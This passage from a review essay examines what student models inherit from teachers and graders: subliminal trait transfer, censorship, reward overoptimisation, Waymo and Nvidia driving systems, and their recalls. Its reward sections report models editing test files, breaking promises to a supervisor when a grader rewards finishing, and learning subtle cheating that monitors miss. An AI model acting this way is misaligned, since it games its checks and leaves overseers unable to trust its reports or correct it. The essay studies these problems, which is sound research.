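The overlap can never be negative. If the trait affects the outputs on those prompts even slightly, the step moves the student towards the teacher. The guarantee no longer holds for a student with different starting weights, because its $J$ is different. The result covers only a small step, so it does not predict how strong the trait will become after full training.

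Later work shows that shared weights make transfer much stronger but are not necessary for it. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) repeated the number experiment with small models, varying what teacher and student had in common. They counted how many students were more likely to name the teacher's favourite animal than any student in a comparison group whose teacher had no such preference.

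| Teacher and student | Students above the whole comparison group | Typical increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia models with the same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia models with different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

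*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that animal preferences did not transfer between two larger models, OLMo and Qwen, in either direction. An OLMo student chose dogs 11.9% of the time before training on numbers from a Qwen teacher that preferred dogs, and 13.2% after. Preferences for cats and tigers did not transfer either. A weak effect seen in small models under some training settings may therefore be negligible in practice when the teacher and student are unrelated.

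Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, which destroyed any pattern in their order. In the Pythia models, this preserved 40% to 92% of the effect, so the frequencies carried much of the preference. In OLMo, it preserved only 5% to 36%. Preferences also passed to the student in on-policy training.

A filter for suspicious content cannot find this kind of signal. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes a method that identifies and blocks a hidden trait without knowing in advance what it is. The method assumes that the teacher shows the trait consistently across tasks, and the experiments covered only one model, with 7 billion parameters.

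### Censorship that transferred once and failed to transfer once

Unwanted traits do not always transfer. *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* (Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla, 2026), a study for CTGT, a company that releases models trained this way, examined political censorship. The teacher was DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model that avoids or softens answers on subjects such as Tiananmen. The student, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, learned financial reasoning from the teacher's outputs.

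They wrote pairs of questions on similar events, one politically sensitive in China and one not. For example, one question asked about the Great Leap Forward famine and its partner asked about the Soviet famine in Ukraine. Four language models from other companies scored each answer for censorship from 0 to 100. The averages below cover up to 76 pairs on political subjects.

| Model | Sensitive question | Matched question | Gap |
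|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 71.2 | 25.8 | +45.5 |
| Student before distillation | 15.8 | 15.3 | +0.4 |
| Student after distillation | 14.1 | 15.5 | -1.4 |

The matched questions distinguish avoidance of one country's politics from a general tendency to avoid difficult subjects. The result is strong evidence that this student did not acquire the censorship. CTGT has a commercial interest in the answer, but it published the questions, models and scoring code.

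The open replication of the Gemini work found the opposite with a different teacher and student. A Llama student with 3 billion parameters denied about 1% of documented facts on sensitive Chinese subjects before training on 20,000 answers from a censored Qwen model, and about 35% afterward. A filter found only four training examples on such subjects, and removing them made little difference.

Neither data set contained much about Chinese politics, so the topic's presence cannot explain the difference. CTGT's student was a large, finished chat model that already answered such questions openly, and it trained on a single subject. The Llama student had only been pretrained, so it had to learn how to behave as an assistant from the teacher's answers, which covered a wide range of subjects. The two experiments also measured censorship differently, and nobody has yet varied these factors one at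 a time.

### How far researchers have tested the explanations

The best-tested explanation is coverage, meaning which situations the training data includes and whose answers it gives. The Gemini experiments tested this directly by changing only the answers to selected prompts. In the replication, adding 660 questions about China with honest answers reduced the Llama student's denials from over 30% to about 5%.

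Coverage could also explain why ordinary data transmits habits better than refusals. A teacher refuses only when someone asks for something harmful, so its answers to a set of harmless prompts may include no refusals, while a readiness to role-play or a preference for risk can affect many of them. But these studies did not compare a refusal and a habit in the same training run. Coverage is also not sufficient, since Zhang and colleagues' students were trained on thousands of harmful requests and still became less safe.

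Researchers have tested how shared starting weights affect transfer by pairing related and unrelated models. Shared starting weights explain much of the transfer through numbers, but they cannot explain how motivated reasoning or blackmail passed between different model families. The teacher and student in the Gemini experiments also had different starting weights.

The clearest evidence that a student can lose its earlier safety training comes from Budathoki and colleagues' comparison without a teacher, in which further training alone did much of the damage. Students can lose other abilities too. Zhang and colleagues found that all three students got worse at mathematics, even when training on simple refusals had made them safer. *Why does off model SFT degrade capabilities* reports that Qwen models lost capabilities when trained on answers from Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, although both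 teachers were stronger. Forgetting does not explain Pathmanathan and Huang's results, however, because their student's unsafe answers resembled its original behaviour, too much of which had survived training.

The idea that students copy only the surface form of a refusal has the least direct support. It fits the finding that simple refusals transferred better than careful discussions, and Pathmanathan and Huang's finding that unsafe answers often still contained reasoning about safety, but both results have other possible explanations. A more direct test would use pairs of requests with nearly the same wording, one harmful and one harmless. A student that had learned only the form of a refusal would tend to treat both requests alike, while a student that had learned the teacher's judgement would refuse only the harmful request.

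## A language model trained against a grader

After training a model to copy example answers, chatbot developers usually train it further with reinforcement learning. The model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. As in the highway study, developers remove the grader after training.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) distinguishes three common sources of the score. With human feedback, a reward model predicts which answers people would prefer. With AI feedback, a language model makes that judgement. With verifiable rewards, a program checks something definite, such as whether code passes its tests.

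### From comparisons to a policy

To collect human feedback, developers show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. The reward model learns to give an answer $y$ to prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. The usual assumption is that only the difference between two scores affects people's choices:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}.$$

Equal scores predict an even split, and a 2-point lead predicts that 88% of people will choose the higher-scoring answer. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

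The chatbot then trains to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model as it was before this stage. The second term is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. It helps to keep the answers fluent and similar to those the reward model learned from, since its scores are less reliable for unfamiliar text.

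For any prompt, the best policy under this objective multiplies the starting probability of each answer by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the starting model invents a citation in 1% of its answers to a question, and the reward model mistakenly scores those answers 2 points higher than the sound ones. The best policy then invents a citation 7% of the time with $\beta = 1$, and 99.6% of the time with $\beta = 0.2$. A stronger penalty limits both the damage from the reward model's mistake and real improvements in the same way.

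Developers can also write rules for the grader to apply. In a *rule-based reward*, they list statements such as "the answer refuses" or "the answer lectures the user" and decide which should be true for each kind of request. A language model estimates how well each statement fits an answer, and the program adds the weighted results to the reward model's score. Like reward code, these rules are easy to read and revise, but they cover only what the developers thought of, and the language model can misapply them.

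### When a higher score stops meaning a better answer

With enough training against an imperfect reward model, a policy's answers get worse while their scores keep rising. Gao and colleagues made early measurements of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Measuring human preferences precisely takes a very large number of comparisons, so they used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of people. They trained a second reward model on its choices between pairs of answers. They then trained policies to raise the second model's score and used the gold-standard model to measure whether the answers had improved.

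The gold-standard score rose at first and then fell. For reinforcement learning, it followed the formula

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})},$$

where $d$ measures how far the policy has drifted and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the reward model. The peak is at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, for example, the true score peaks at a drift of 2.7 and is back at its starting level by 7.4. Over-optimisation also occurred when the researchers left the policy unchanged and simply picked the highest-scoring of several answers, so reinforcement learning is not the only cause.

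The gold-standard model made the experiment possible, but it also means the curves show how one model's scores diverge from another model's rather than from human judgement. A developer without such a model can't easily tell when training has passed the peak. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of comparison data but found no clear law for its effect.

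Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov et al., 2024) found the same rise and fall in quality with these methods, as judged by GPT-4. The formula fitted well, but a quadratic curve in $d$ did too, so the pattern is better established than the exact equation. Correcting for a known preference for long answers did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

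### Equal scores for different reasons

Even when a grader makes no mistakes in training, its scores may not show what the policy has learned. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a well-known earlier experiment in which an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a level. The agent learned to run to the right, and as long as the coin stayed there, it scored the same as an agent that looked for coins.

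A chatbot's grader can play the same role as the right-hand end of the level. Suppose a model learns to repair programs, and the grader gives 1 point if all the tests pass. The test file is locked during training. The model could learn a policy that aims for a working program or one that aims for a passing grade.

| Situation | Aims for a working program | Aims for a passing grade |
|---|---|---|
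| Training, with the test file locked | Repairs the program | Repairs the program |
| In use, with an editable test file and a very hard test | Reports that one test still fails | Edits the test |
| In use, with no tests and no sign of a grader | Tries to write a working program | Unknown |

Both policies score 1 on every training task, so the scores do not favour either one. Adding thousands more tasks with locked files would not change this. In the second row, the grader checks whether the tests pass but not whether they are still the original tests. This gap did not matter in training, where the files were locked.

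The third row is harder to predict. A policy that aims for approval could become careless when it expects no grader. It could also behave well, as *Physics of RL* suggests, by working out what a good grader would reward if there were one. Developers may not even know whether the model expects a grader. OpenAI reports that, late in one training run, a model's reasoning about oversight became so elaborate that researchers often could not tell whether it thought it was being tested.

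Højmark and colleagues use *reward-seeking* to mean how far a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. It differs from *reward hacking*, which is exploiting a flaw to get a high score. A model that always skips difficult tests may be following a narrow habit without representing a grader. A reward-seeker may also behave perfectly as long as good behaviour earns the reward.

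### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues changed a model's beliefs about its grader and measured how its behaviour changed, in order to separate the two kinds of policy. They used four versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run meant only to improve its capabilities. None had received safety training, so they differed from the publicly released o3.

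The researchers trained the model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts that described the grader's preference as a fact. Telling the model directly would be a poor test, because a capable model may recognise the statement as a trick. The documents described what each party wanted but never showed an AI system acting on it, so the model had no behaviour to copy.

One of the preferences concerned two equivalent ways to build a list in the programming language Python, a *comprehension* and a *for-loop*. If a model learns that the grader likes comprehensions and starts writing more of them, it may be seeking reward, or it may have inferred that users like them too. The researchers therefore always set two parties against each other. One copy of the model learned that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and another copy learned the reverse. With $G$ for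 the grader, $D$ for the opposing party, $f$ for comprehensions and $\neg f$ for loops, the measure is

$$\text{gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

A model that always writes comprehensions has a gap of zero, because its habit cancels out. A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), mostly compares log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, instead of the rates $p$ themselves, because a rate already close to 100% has little room to rise.

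They repeated this for three features of coding style and every pairing of four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. This required 36 separately trained copies of each of the four versions. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour over each of the other three parties grew from the earliest version to the latest. The gaps among those three changed comparatively little. The trend was strong in two of the four tests the paper analyses most closely and mixed in the other two.

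The same method also produced a difference in honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then finds it cannot finish the task without the tool. The figures show the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty | Believes the grader rewards honesty and OpenAI's leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
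|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A developer who saw only the 9% might think the late version was more honest. The result also held in a second test, where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports. The gaps are more informative than the levels, because both sets of documents made the early version break far fewer promises than it had before. Højmark and colleagues suspect that so much text about honesty made the model more honest in general.

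The researchers checked the method on models whose tendencies they already knew. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two open models to pass coding tests by editing the test files. The average gap on comprehensions was 86 points for gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the unmodified model, and 15 points for Kimi K2.5, compared with 2. The researchers also trained models to please one particular party. The method identified the right party in most cases, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests.

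The unmodified gpt-oss-120b is a finished, public model, so its 33-point gap suggests that following the grader's preference is not limited to unfinished models. However, some of the documents presented that preference as a mark of expert code, so a model might follow it only to write good code. This could affect the size of the gap, but it is a weaker explanation for the trend across versions of o3, because they all learned from the same documents.

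Later versions might also have absorbed the documents better, or recalled them more often because they reasoned for longer. The researchers found that neither possibility adequately explained the trend. If better absorption were the whole cause, the gaps between users, leadership and the law should also have grown.

The trend comes from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short. Even models that repeated the invented facts correctly when asked did not always mention them when they were relevant. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents many times to get reliable results. They warn that finding no effect in a new model could mean either that the model does not seek reward or that the documents did not work.

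That makes the one published replication hard to interpret. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The effect did not appear. Olmo's training may not produce reward-seeking, or the documents may have worked less well on a different model. The author published the code, documents and all outputs, so others can look for the reason.

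### Why training might spread reward-seeking

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever led to a high score, including habits of reasoning. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) presents a mathematical framework, *trait selection decomposition*, for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

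Training on a variety of tasks could favor general habits over tricks that work on only one kind of task. Suppose a training run contains 1,000 successful attempts, and each one raises the odds of the habit behind it by 1%. If all the attempts come from one kind of task, a trick that works only on that kind can be reinforced up to 1,000 times, the same as a general habit. If they come equally from 100 kinds of task, each narrow trick can be reinforced at most 10 times, which would raise its odds by about 10%. A habit that works on every task can still be reinforced 1,000 times, which would multiply its odds by about 21,000.

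*Physics of RL*, an earlier post, explored this by simulating competition between reward-seeking and task-specific skills. The rarer reward-seeking was at the start, the more varied the training had to be before it took over. It took over only under certain assumptions, mainly that thinking about the reward improves the score on average and that reward-seeking carries over to new tasks at least as well as the task-specific skills do. The post calls several of the simulation's other assumptions unrealistic, including that reward-seeking is either present or absent in each attempt.

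However, variety can explain only why a model would learn a general habit rather than a narrow trick, not why it would learn to seek reward rather than to help the user. A reader of the post pointed out that arithmetic also carries over from one task to another, and the same is true of trying to do what the user asked. Reward-seeking would have an advantage only if the grader rewarded something other than what the user wanted in some tasks, or if reward-seeking were easier to learn.

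Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of several motives that training could reinforce in every task. Another is a hidden long-term goal that the model protects by scoring well. This motive takes an extra step of reasoning, because the model must seek a high score only while doing so serves the goal. Training never requires the model to apply that condition, so the condition might fade and leave a model that just seeks the score. Højmark and colleagues' measure cannot distinguish the two motives, because under oversight both lead the model to do what it believes the grader rewards.

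### What a model learns from a grader it can exploit

The grader's blind spots can matter during training as well as after it. If the model finds one, the grader rewards it for cheating, and the model can start cheating in other situations too.

Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, built a small environment to measure how models start to cheat a grader. The model can earn the reward by solving a mathematical problem or by tampering with the program that checks the answer. A separate check records whether the solution is correct, so the researchers can count how often the model cheats. They first trained open models on another model's answers. When as little as 1% of those answers contained cheating, the students learned to cheat, and the behaviour resurfaced during later reinforcement learning, which made it more common and spread it beyond the original kind of task. A flaw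 that a student inherits through distillation can therefore stay rare until a grader starts to reward it.

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in November 2025 that models which learned to exploit flawed graders in training also became misaligned in other ways. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) independently reproduced this kind of spread from cheating to other misalignment in an open environment, using four or five training runs per condition. Closing the environment's loopholes reduced the spread.

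*Inoculation prompting*, in which the training instructions tell the model that exploiting the grader is acceptable, also reduced the harm. The same cheating then no longer breaks the developers' instructions. If changing the instructions can reduce the harm, the cheating alone does not cause it. Plausibly, a model rewarded for breaking its instructions learns to disregard them more widely. However, Højmark and colleagues cite later evidence that inoculation can still lead to undesirable behaviour.

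*Shallow Beliefs* also tried to protect the model with invented documents, as Højmark and colleagues did. The model seemed to have absorbed the intended belief, but learning to cheat still made it more misaligned. A belief that shows up in tests may therefore have little influence on what a model learns next, which makes it harder to conclude much from a result like Olmo's. This doesn't undermine the gaps measured in o3, because a belief with no influence would produce no gap.

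Adding a monitor that lowers the reward when it detects cheating can train the model to cheat in ways the monitor usually misses. Suppose honest work earns 0.4 points on average and any successful cheat earns 1, with a penalty of 1 if the monitor catches it. If the monitor catches 90% of crude cheating and 20% of subtle cheating, crude cheating earns 0.1 on average and subtle cheating earns 0.8. Training then favours subtle cheating, because it earns more than honest work.

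*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Cloud, 2026) found that penalties taught models to cheat in undetected ways. It proposed keeping the monitor out of the reward, so that the model earns no extra reward for evading it. The method adds a small set of extra weights to the model. When the monitor flags an attempt, training on that attempt changes only those weights. The developers delete them after training, which removes much of the learned cheating.

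In tests on models of 135 million to 8 billion parameters, deleting the extra weights reduced or stopped the cheating, and the models kept their improved performance on the intended tasks. Cloud reports a similar effect when a 32-billion-parameter student learned from a stronger model's answers, some of which contained cheating.

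## Driverless cars with large teachers and small onboard students

Developers of driverless cars train with models too large to run in a vehicle, then install smaller ones. Unlike most of the researchers discussed so far, they also keep using some of the safety components. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, described its approach in two posts, *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* in December 2025 and *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* in August 2026. The chipmaker Nvidia publishes large driving models that other companies can download and use as teachers.

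### What Waymo leaves out of the car

Waymo begins with one large network, which it calls its foundation model. The first part combines data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with lasers) into a description of the surroundings. The second, a vision-language model trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. For example, if a vehicle ahead is on fire but the lanes are clear, it can suggest turning round or taking another route. The third part uses the outputs of the other two to predict what other road users will do and to plan the car's path.

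Waymo adapts the foundation model to three jobs. For each job, it trains a large teacher and distils it into a smaller student.

| Job | Large teacher | Smaller student |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | Generates safe, comfortable and lawful actions | Plans the car's path in real time |
| Simulator | Creates detailed, realistic traffic scenes | Runs the huge number of simulated drives needed for training and testing |
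| Critic | Judges driving, to help train the students and build test sets | Searches driving logs for problems and rates the driving |

None of the three large teachers runs in the car. They are also too expensive to run in a data centre for hundreds of millions of miles, so the simulator and critic have students too.

The car may still have a vision-language model. Waymo says the onboard network mirrors the structure of the foundation model, which includes one. In August, Waymo said such models are too slow for real-time control and instead give the driver "hints" about difficult scenes. It has not specified whether the model giving those hints runs in the car or elsewhere.

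Waymo describes its teachers as larger than the students but doesn't say they receive more information. If both receive the same sensor data, the student falls short only in capacity. But a teacher that works from recorded drives could also use what happened a few seconds later, which the car can't observe when it has to act. Waymo has not said whether the teachers for its driver models do this.

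### The check that stays in the car

Waymo's cars carry a runtime guard, which the company calls a validation layer. Waymo says this separate AI-based system checks every path the driving software proposes against physical limits and traffic law. It acts as a "hard backstop" if a path would break a limit or risk a collision.

Keeping the guard avoids the loss of safety that researchers found when they switched off a shield after training. The guard works better if it and the student make different mistakes. Suppose the student proposes a dangerous path once in 10,000 situations, and the guard misses one dangerous path in 1,000. If their errors are unrelated, a dangerous path gets through once in 10 million situations. But if the guard misses a tenth of the dangerous paths because it makes the same error as the student, such as treating a closed lane as open, one gets through about once in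 100,000 situations, 100 times as often.

Waymo calls its layer independent, but in December it listed "signals for trajectory validation" among the foundation model's outputs, alongside the planned path. The layer may therefore get some of its information from the network it is checking. Neither post gives the layer's rejection rate or the share of dangerous paths it misses.

Other developers rely more on a single network that turns sensor data directly into steering commands. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as examples. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that purely end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at its scale. He gave no test results, and Axios pointed out that the safety standards Waymo favours would also help it against newer competitors.

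### A critic that keeps working after deployment

Waymo's critic appears to act as a grader during training, when the driver receives rewards and penalties in simulation. It also remains in use after the driver's training ends. Waymo has it examine the millions of miles its cars drive each week, as well as tens of billions of simulated miles. The company uses the results to improve the driver in four steps:

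1. The critic flags poor driving in the logs.
2. Waymo generates a better response to the same event and adds it to the training data.
3. The retrained driver runs in the simulator, and the critic checks whether the problem is gone.
4. Waymo releases the new driver if it passes the company's safety review.

The critic can find a mistake in a log, but only after the car has made it. It also checks the correction, so if it fails to recognise some kind of bad driving, it may miss both the problem and a failed correction.

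Waymo argues that without a critic, the driver would be "grading its own homework". But the driver, simulator and critic all come from the same foundation model, so they could share blind spots. Waymo also uses human reviewers and feedback from riders and local communities, which should catch some of what the critic misses.

### Nvidia's downloadable teacher

Nvidia's teachers belong to a family of models called Alpamayo. The latest version, Alpamayo 2 Super, has 34 billion parameters, according to Nvidia's *LLM Info* (2026). Of these, 32 billion are in a vision-language model and 2.3 billion are in a component called the action expert. The model takes video from up to seven cameras, explains in writing what the car should do and why, and plans a path for the next 6.4 seconds.

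According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), the vision-language model in the Alpamayo design first writes the explanation. The action expert then turns random noise into a path using the vision-language model's internal activity, including its activity for the images and the explanation. Because the action expert does not work from the written words alone, the explanation could differ from what determined the path. Nvidia uses reinforcement learning to make the two agree and reports that this improved their consistency by 37% in the first Alpamayo model.

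Alpamayo 2 Super needed about 76 gigabytes of memory when running with seven cameras, according to its model card, *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026). The in-car computer that Nvidia intends for the student models has 64 gigabytes. Storing the weights less precisely would save memory, but Nvidia expects developers to distil the model as well. A student can learn to match either the teacher's outputs or its internal activity. In August 2026, Nvidia expected the first production cars with distilled models in late 2026 or early 2027.

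Developers can also use Alpamayo to write explanations for their own recorded drives. By default, the model's input includes the path the car went on to take, as Nvidia explains in a technical post. That path is privileged information. Suppose a recorded car brakes because a child is about to appear from behind a van. The input shows that the car will brake, but the child may not yet be visible, so the model could attribute the braking to a visible traffic cone. A student trained on that label would learn the wrong reason. Developers can avoid giving the model the real future path by having it predict a path first and explain that one instead.

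Nvidia also suggests using the large model to evaluate the smaller models that run in cars. This could show where a student differs from its teacher, but not where both make the same mistake.

### Does the student keep the teacher's performance?

Waymo says that distillation lets it "retain the superior performance of large models" in smaller ones, but gives no figures. Neither Waymo's two posts nor Nvidia's pages on Alpamayo compare a teacher with its distilled student on any safety measure.

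Waymo also argues that students improve more with scale when they learn from a large teacher. That could be true even if the students remain well below the teacher's level. Earlier experiments give good reason to expect a teacher to help, but less reason to expect the student to keep all of the teacher's ability. In the touch-sensor study, the student nearly matched its teacher on average but lost most of the benefit of touch on one task.

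An average can hide a large loss in rare situations. Suppose 1 in 10,000 driving scenes has a closed lane. The teacher handles 99% of these scenes correctly and the student 90%, and they do equally well in all other scenes. The student fails at closed lanes ten times as often, but its overall success rate is only 0.0009 percentage points lower.

Nvidia's published results compare Alpamayo 2 Super with Alpamayo 1.5 Nano, an earlier model with 10 billion parameters. The smaller model is also a teacher and did not learn from the larger one.

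| Test | Alpamayo 1.5 Nano (10 billion) | Alpamayo 2 Super (34 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Driving score in 913 simulated scenes (higher is better) | 1.37 ± 0.10 | 1.50 ± 0.13 |
| Distance from the recorded path in 1,434 difficult cases (lower is better) | 0.916 m | 0.911 m |

The simulation scores have overlapping error ranges and the distances differ by half a centimetre, so more than tripling the model's size made little measurable difference on these tests. The distance result is limited evidence in favour of small students, because it uses the closest of six proposed paths, while a car has to choose one. It also compares that path with a fixed recording, so it cannot show how one mistake leads to another. Nvidia acknowledges this limit and uses the simulation to look for collisions and other failures that develop as the model drives.

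In simulation, Nvidia's first Alpamayo model had 35% fewer close encounters than a model that planned paths without written reasoning. A student that copied the teacher's paths but left out the reasoning to save time might lose some of that benefit.

A company could measure what distillation loses by running the teacher and student through the same simulated hazards, with the guard off, and reporting the results for each type of hazard. Waymo could not practically run its teacher for hundreds of millions of miles, but it could run it on a selection of difficult scenes.

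The two companies have made different kinds of evidence public.

| Company | What others can examine | What rests on the company's word |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | A peer-reviewed study of crash rates, recall reports and government investigations | That students keep their teachers' performance, that the guard is independent and effective, and that the critic finds problems and confirms corrections |
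| Nvidia | The teacher's weights, the code to run it, the simulator and some of the driving data | Results on private test sets, and that developers can distil the teacher into a student safe enough for production cars |

In its model card for the teacher, Nvidia advises developers to do further testing for their own vehicles before deployment.

### Waymo's crash record

The best evidence for the safety of Waymo's cars comes from their crash rates. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (2025), compared 56.7 million miles without a human driver with benchmarks for human drivers. The researchers work for Waymo, but the study appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, *Traffic Injury Prevention*. Waymo summarises the main reductions, which count crashes regardless of who was at fault:

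| Type of crash | Reduction compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Injuries to pedestrians | 92% |
| Injuries to cyclists | 82% |
| Injuries to motorcyclists | 82% |
| Injuries in crashes at intersections | 96% |

In its own later analysis, covering 170 million miles, Waymo reported 92% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries and 82% fewer with any injury. These differences are strong evidence that the service crashes less often than people do in similar conditions.

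The crash rate does not show how much of the safety comes from the student, or whether the student would be safe alone, because the system on the road also includes the validation layer, detailed maps, several kinds of sensor, remote staff who answer the car's questions, and managers who can keep the cars off certain roads. Accident rates recorded during training have the same limitation. Passengers need only the combination to work, but a developer who wanted to reuse the student without the guard would need to know how much the student contributes.

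The record also combines many software versions, so it may reveal little about the latest one. Waymo limits the comparison on its public safety page to surface streets, not freeways. These figures count crashes, so they leave out dangerous or illegal driving that doesn't cause one.

### Recalls and investigations

Several recent problems involved that kind of driving. In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles because some had stopped for a school bus and then driven past while its red lights were still flashing. Waymo explained the cause to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of buses. After an August 2025 update changed how they predicted other road users' behavior, some cars wrongly concluded that they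 were blocking the bus and drove on. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

A change to one part of the software had therefore made an older feature dangerous. Waymo wrote a correction, which passed its validation and reached every car by 17 November 2025. But most of the incidents in the government's investigation happened after that date. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the correction was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that schools had recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta.

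At least one later incident involved human error. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker a query about whether the bus's signals were on. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus was picking up children, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The onboard student model had stopped correctly, and the mistake came from the remote worker, who was also part of the deployed system.

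Waymo's cars also entered closed freeway construction zones 13 times in April and May 2026. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo told the regulator that the cars had failed to recognise the zones, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. It updated the software and resumed freeway driving on 25 June.

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports 11 more closed-lane incidents involving Waymo's cars between 1 October and 9 November. California banned the cars from its freeways, calling the operations an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide and recalled 4,488 vehicles. The company reported no collisions or injuries from these incidents and was still working on a fix in late November.

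These incidents happened after Waymo had described its validation layer as a hard backstop that checks traffic law, so the layer evidently did not keep the cars out of the closed lanes. If the whole system had classified a closed lane as open, a path into it would have appeared legal. A car may also detect a hazard but respond too weakly. In May 2026, Waymo reported in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that on faster roads its cars might detect a flooded lane and slow down without stopping.

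Another November recall concerned police officers directing traffic, the example Waymo had used in August to explain why it needs vision-language models. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that one car followed an officer's directions, but something then blocked its view of the officer and there was a collision. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November.

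None of these public accounts lists distillation as a cause. The recall reports treat the driving software as a single component, so readers cannot tell from them whether the large teacher would have made the same mistakes. Waymo could test this by running the teacher on the sensor recordings from each incident and checking which path it chooses.

One case closely resembles the parked van in the driving example. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo reported minor injuries, and NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation. It was drop-off time, and other children and a crossing guard were nearby. The car could not have seen the child through the SUV, but it could have observed these signs that a child might appear. A test of the student would need to measure how much it slows down in such a place before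 any hidden child becomes visible.

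## Testing a policy after its teacher or critic is gone

A developer who has tested a large teacher thoroughly would like that work to count for the student too. The argument for this has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The teacher is safe.
2. On test data, the student nearly always does what the teacher does.
3. Therefore the student is safe.

Both premises can be true and the conclusion false.

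### When a student does inherit its teacher's safety

A stricter version of the argument is valid. Suppose the teacher and the student each start the same drive, and neither chooses actions at random. As long as the student picks the teacher's action every time, the two cars go through the same events. The student can therefore crash where the teacher would not only if they have disagreed at least once. If they disagree on a share $\epsilon$ of the decisions in the teacher's drives, and each drive has $T$ decisions, then

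$$P(\text{student fails}) \;\le\; P(\text{teacher fails}) + T\epsilon.$$

A one-minute drive with ten decisions a second has 600 decisions. If the student agrees with the teacher on 99.9% of them, $T\epsilon$ is 0.6, so the student could fail on up to 60% of drives even if the teacher never fails. To guarantee at most one extra failure in 10,000 drives, the student could disagree only once in 6 million decisions. Most disagreements are harmless, such as braking a moment early, so a real student may fail much less often than this limit, but the agreement rate alone can't show whether it does.

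Agreement with the teacher is also an average, so if one decision in 1,000 involves a hazard, a student could get every hazard wrong and still agree 99.9% of the time.

A student that lacks information its teacher has cannot reach the required level of agreement. At the parked van, no student can match the informed teacher on more than 90% of passes. The teacher can drive on safely because it has checked that nobody is there, but the student drives on without that check. If a pedestrian were there on only 1 pass in 1,000, a test set of 500 passes would have a 61% chance of containing no pedestrians, in which case a student that never brakes would score 100%.

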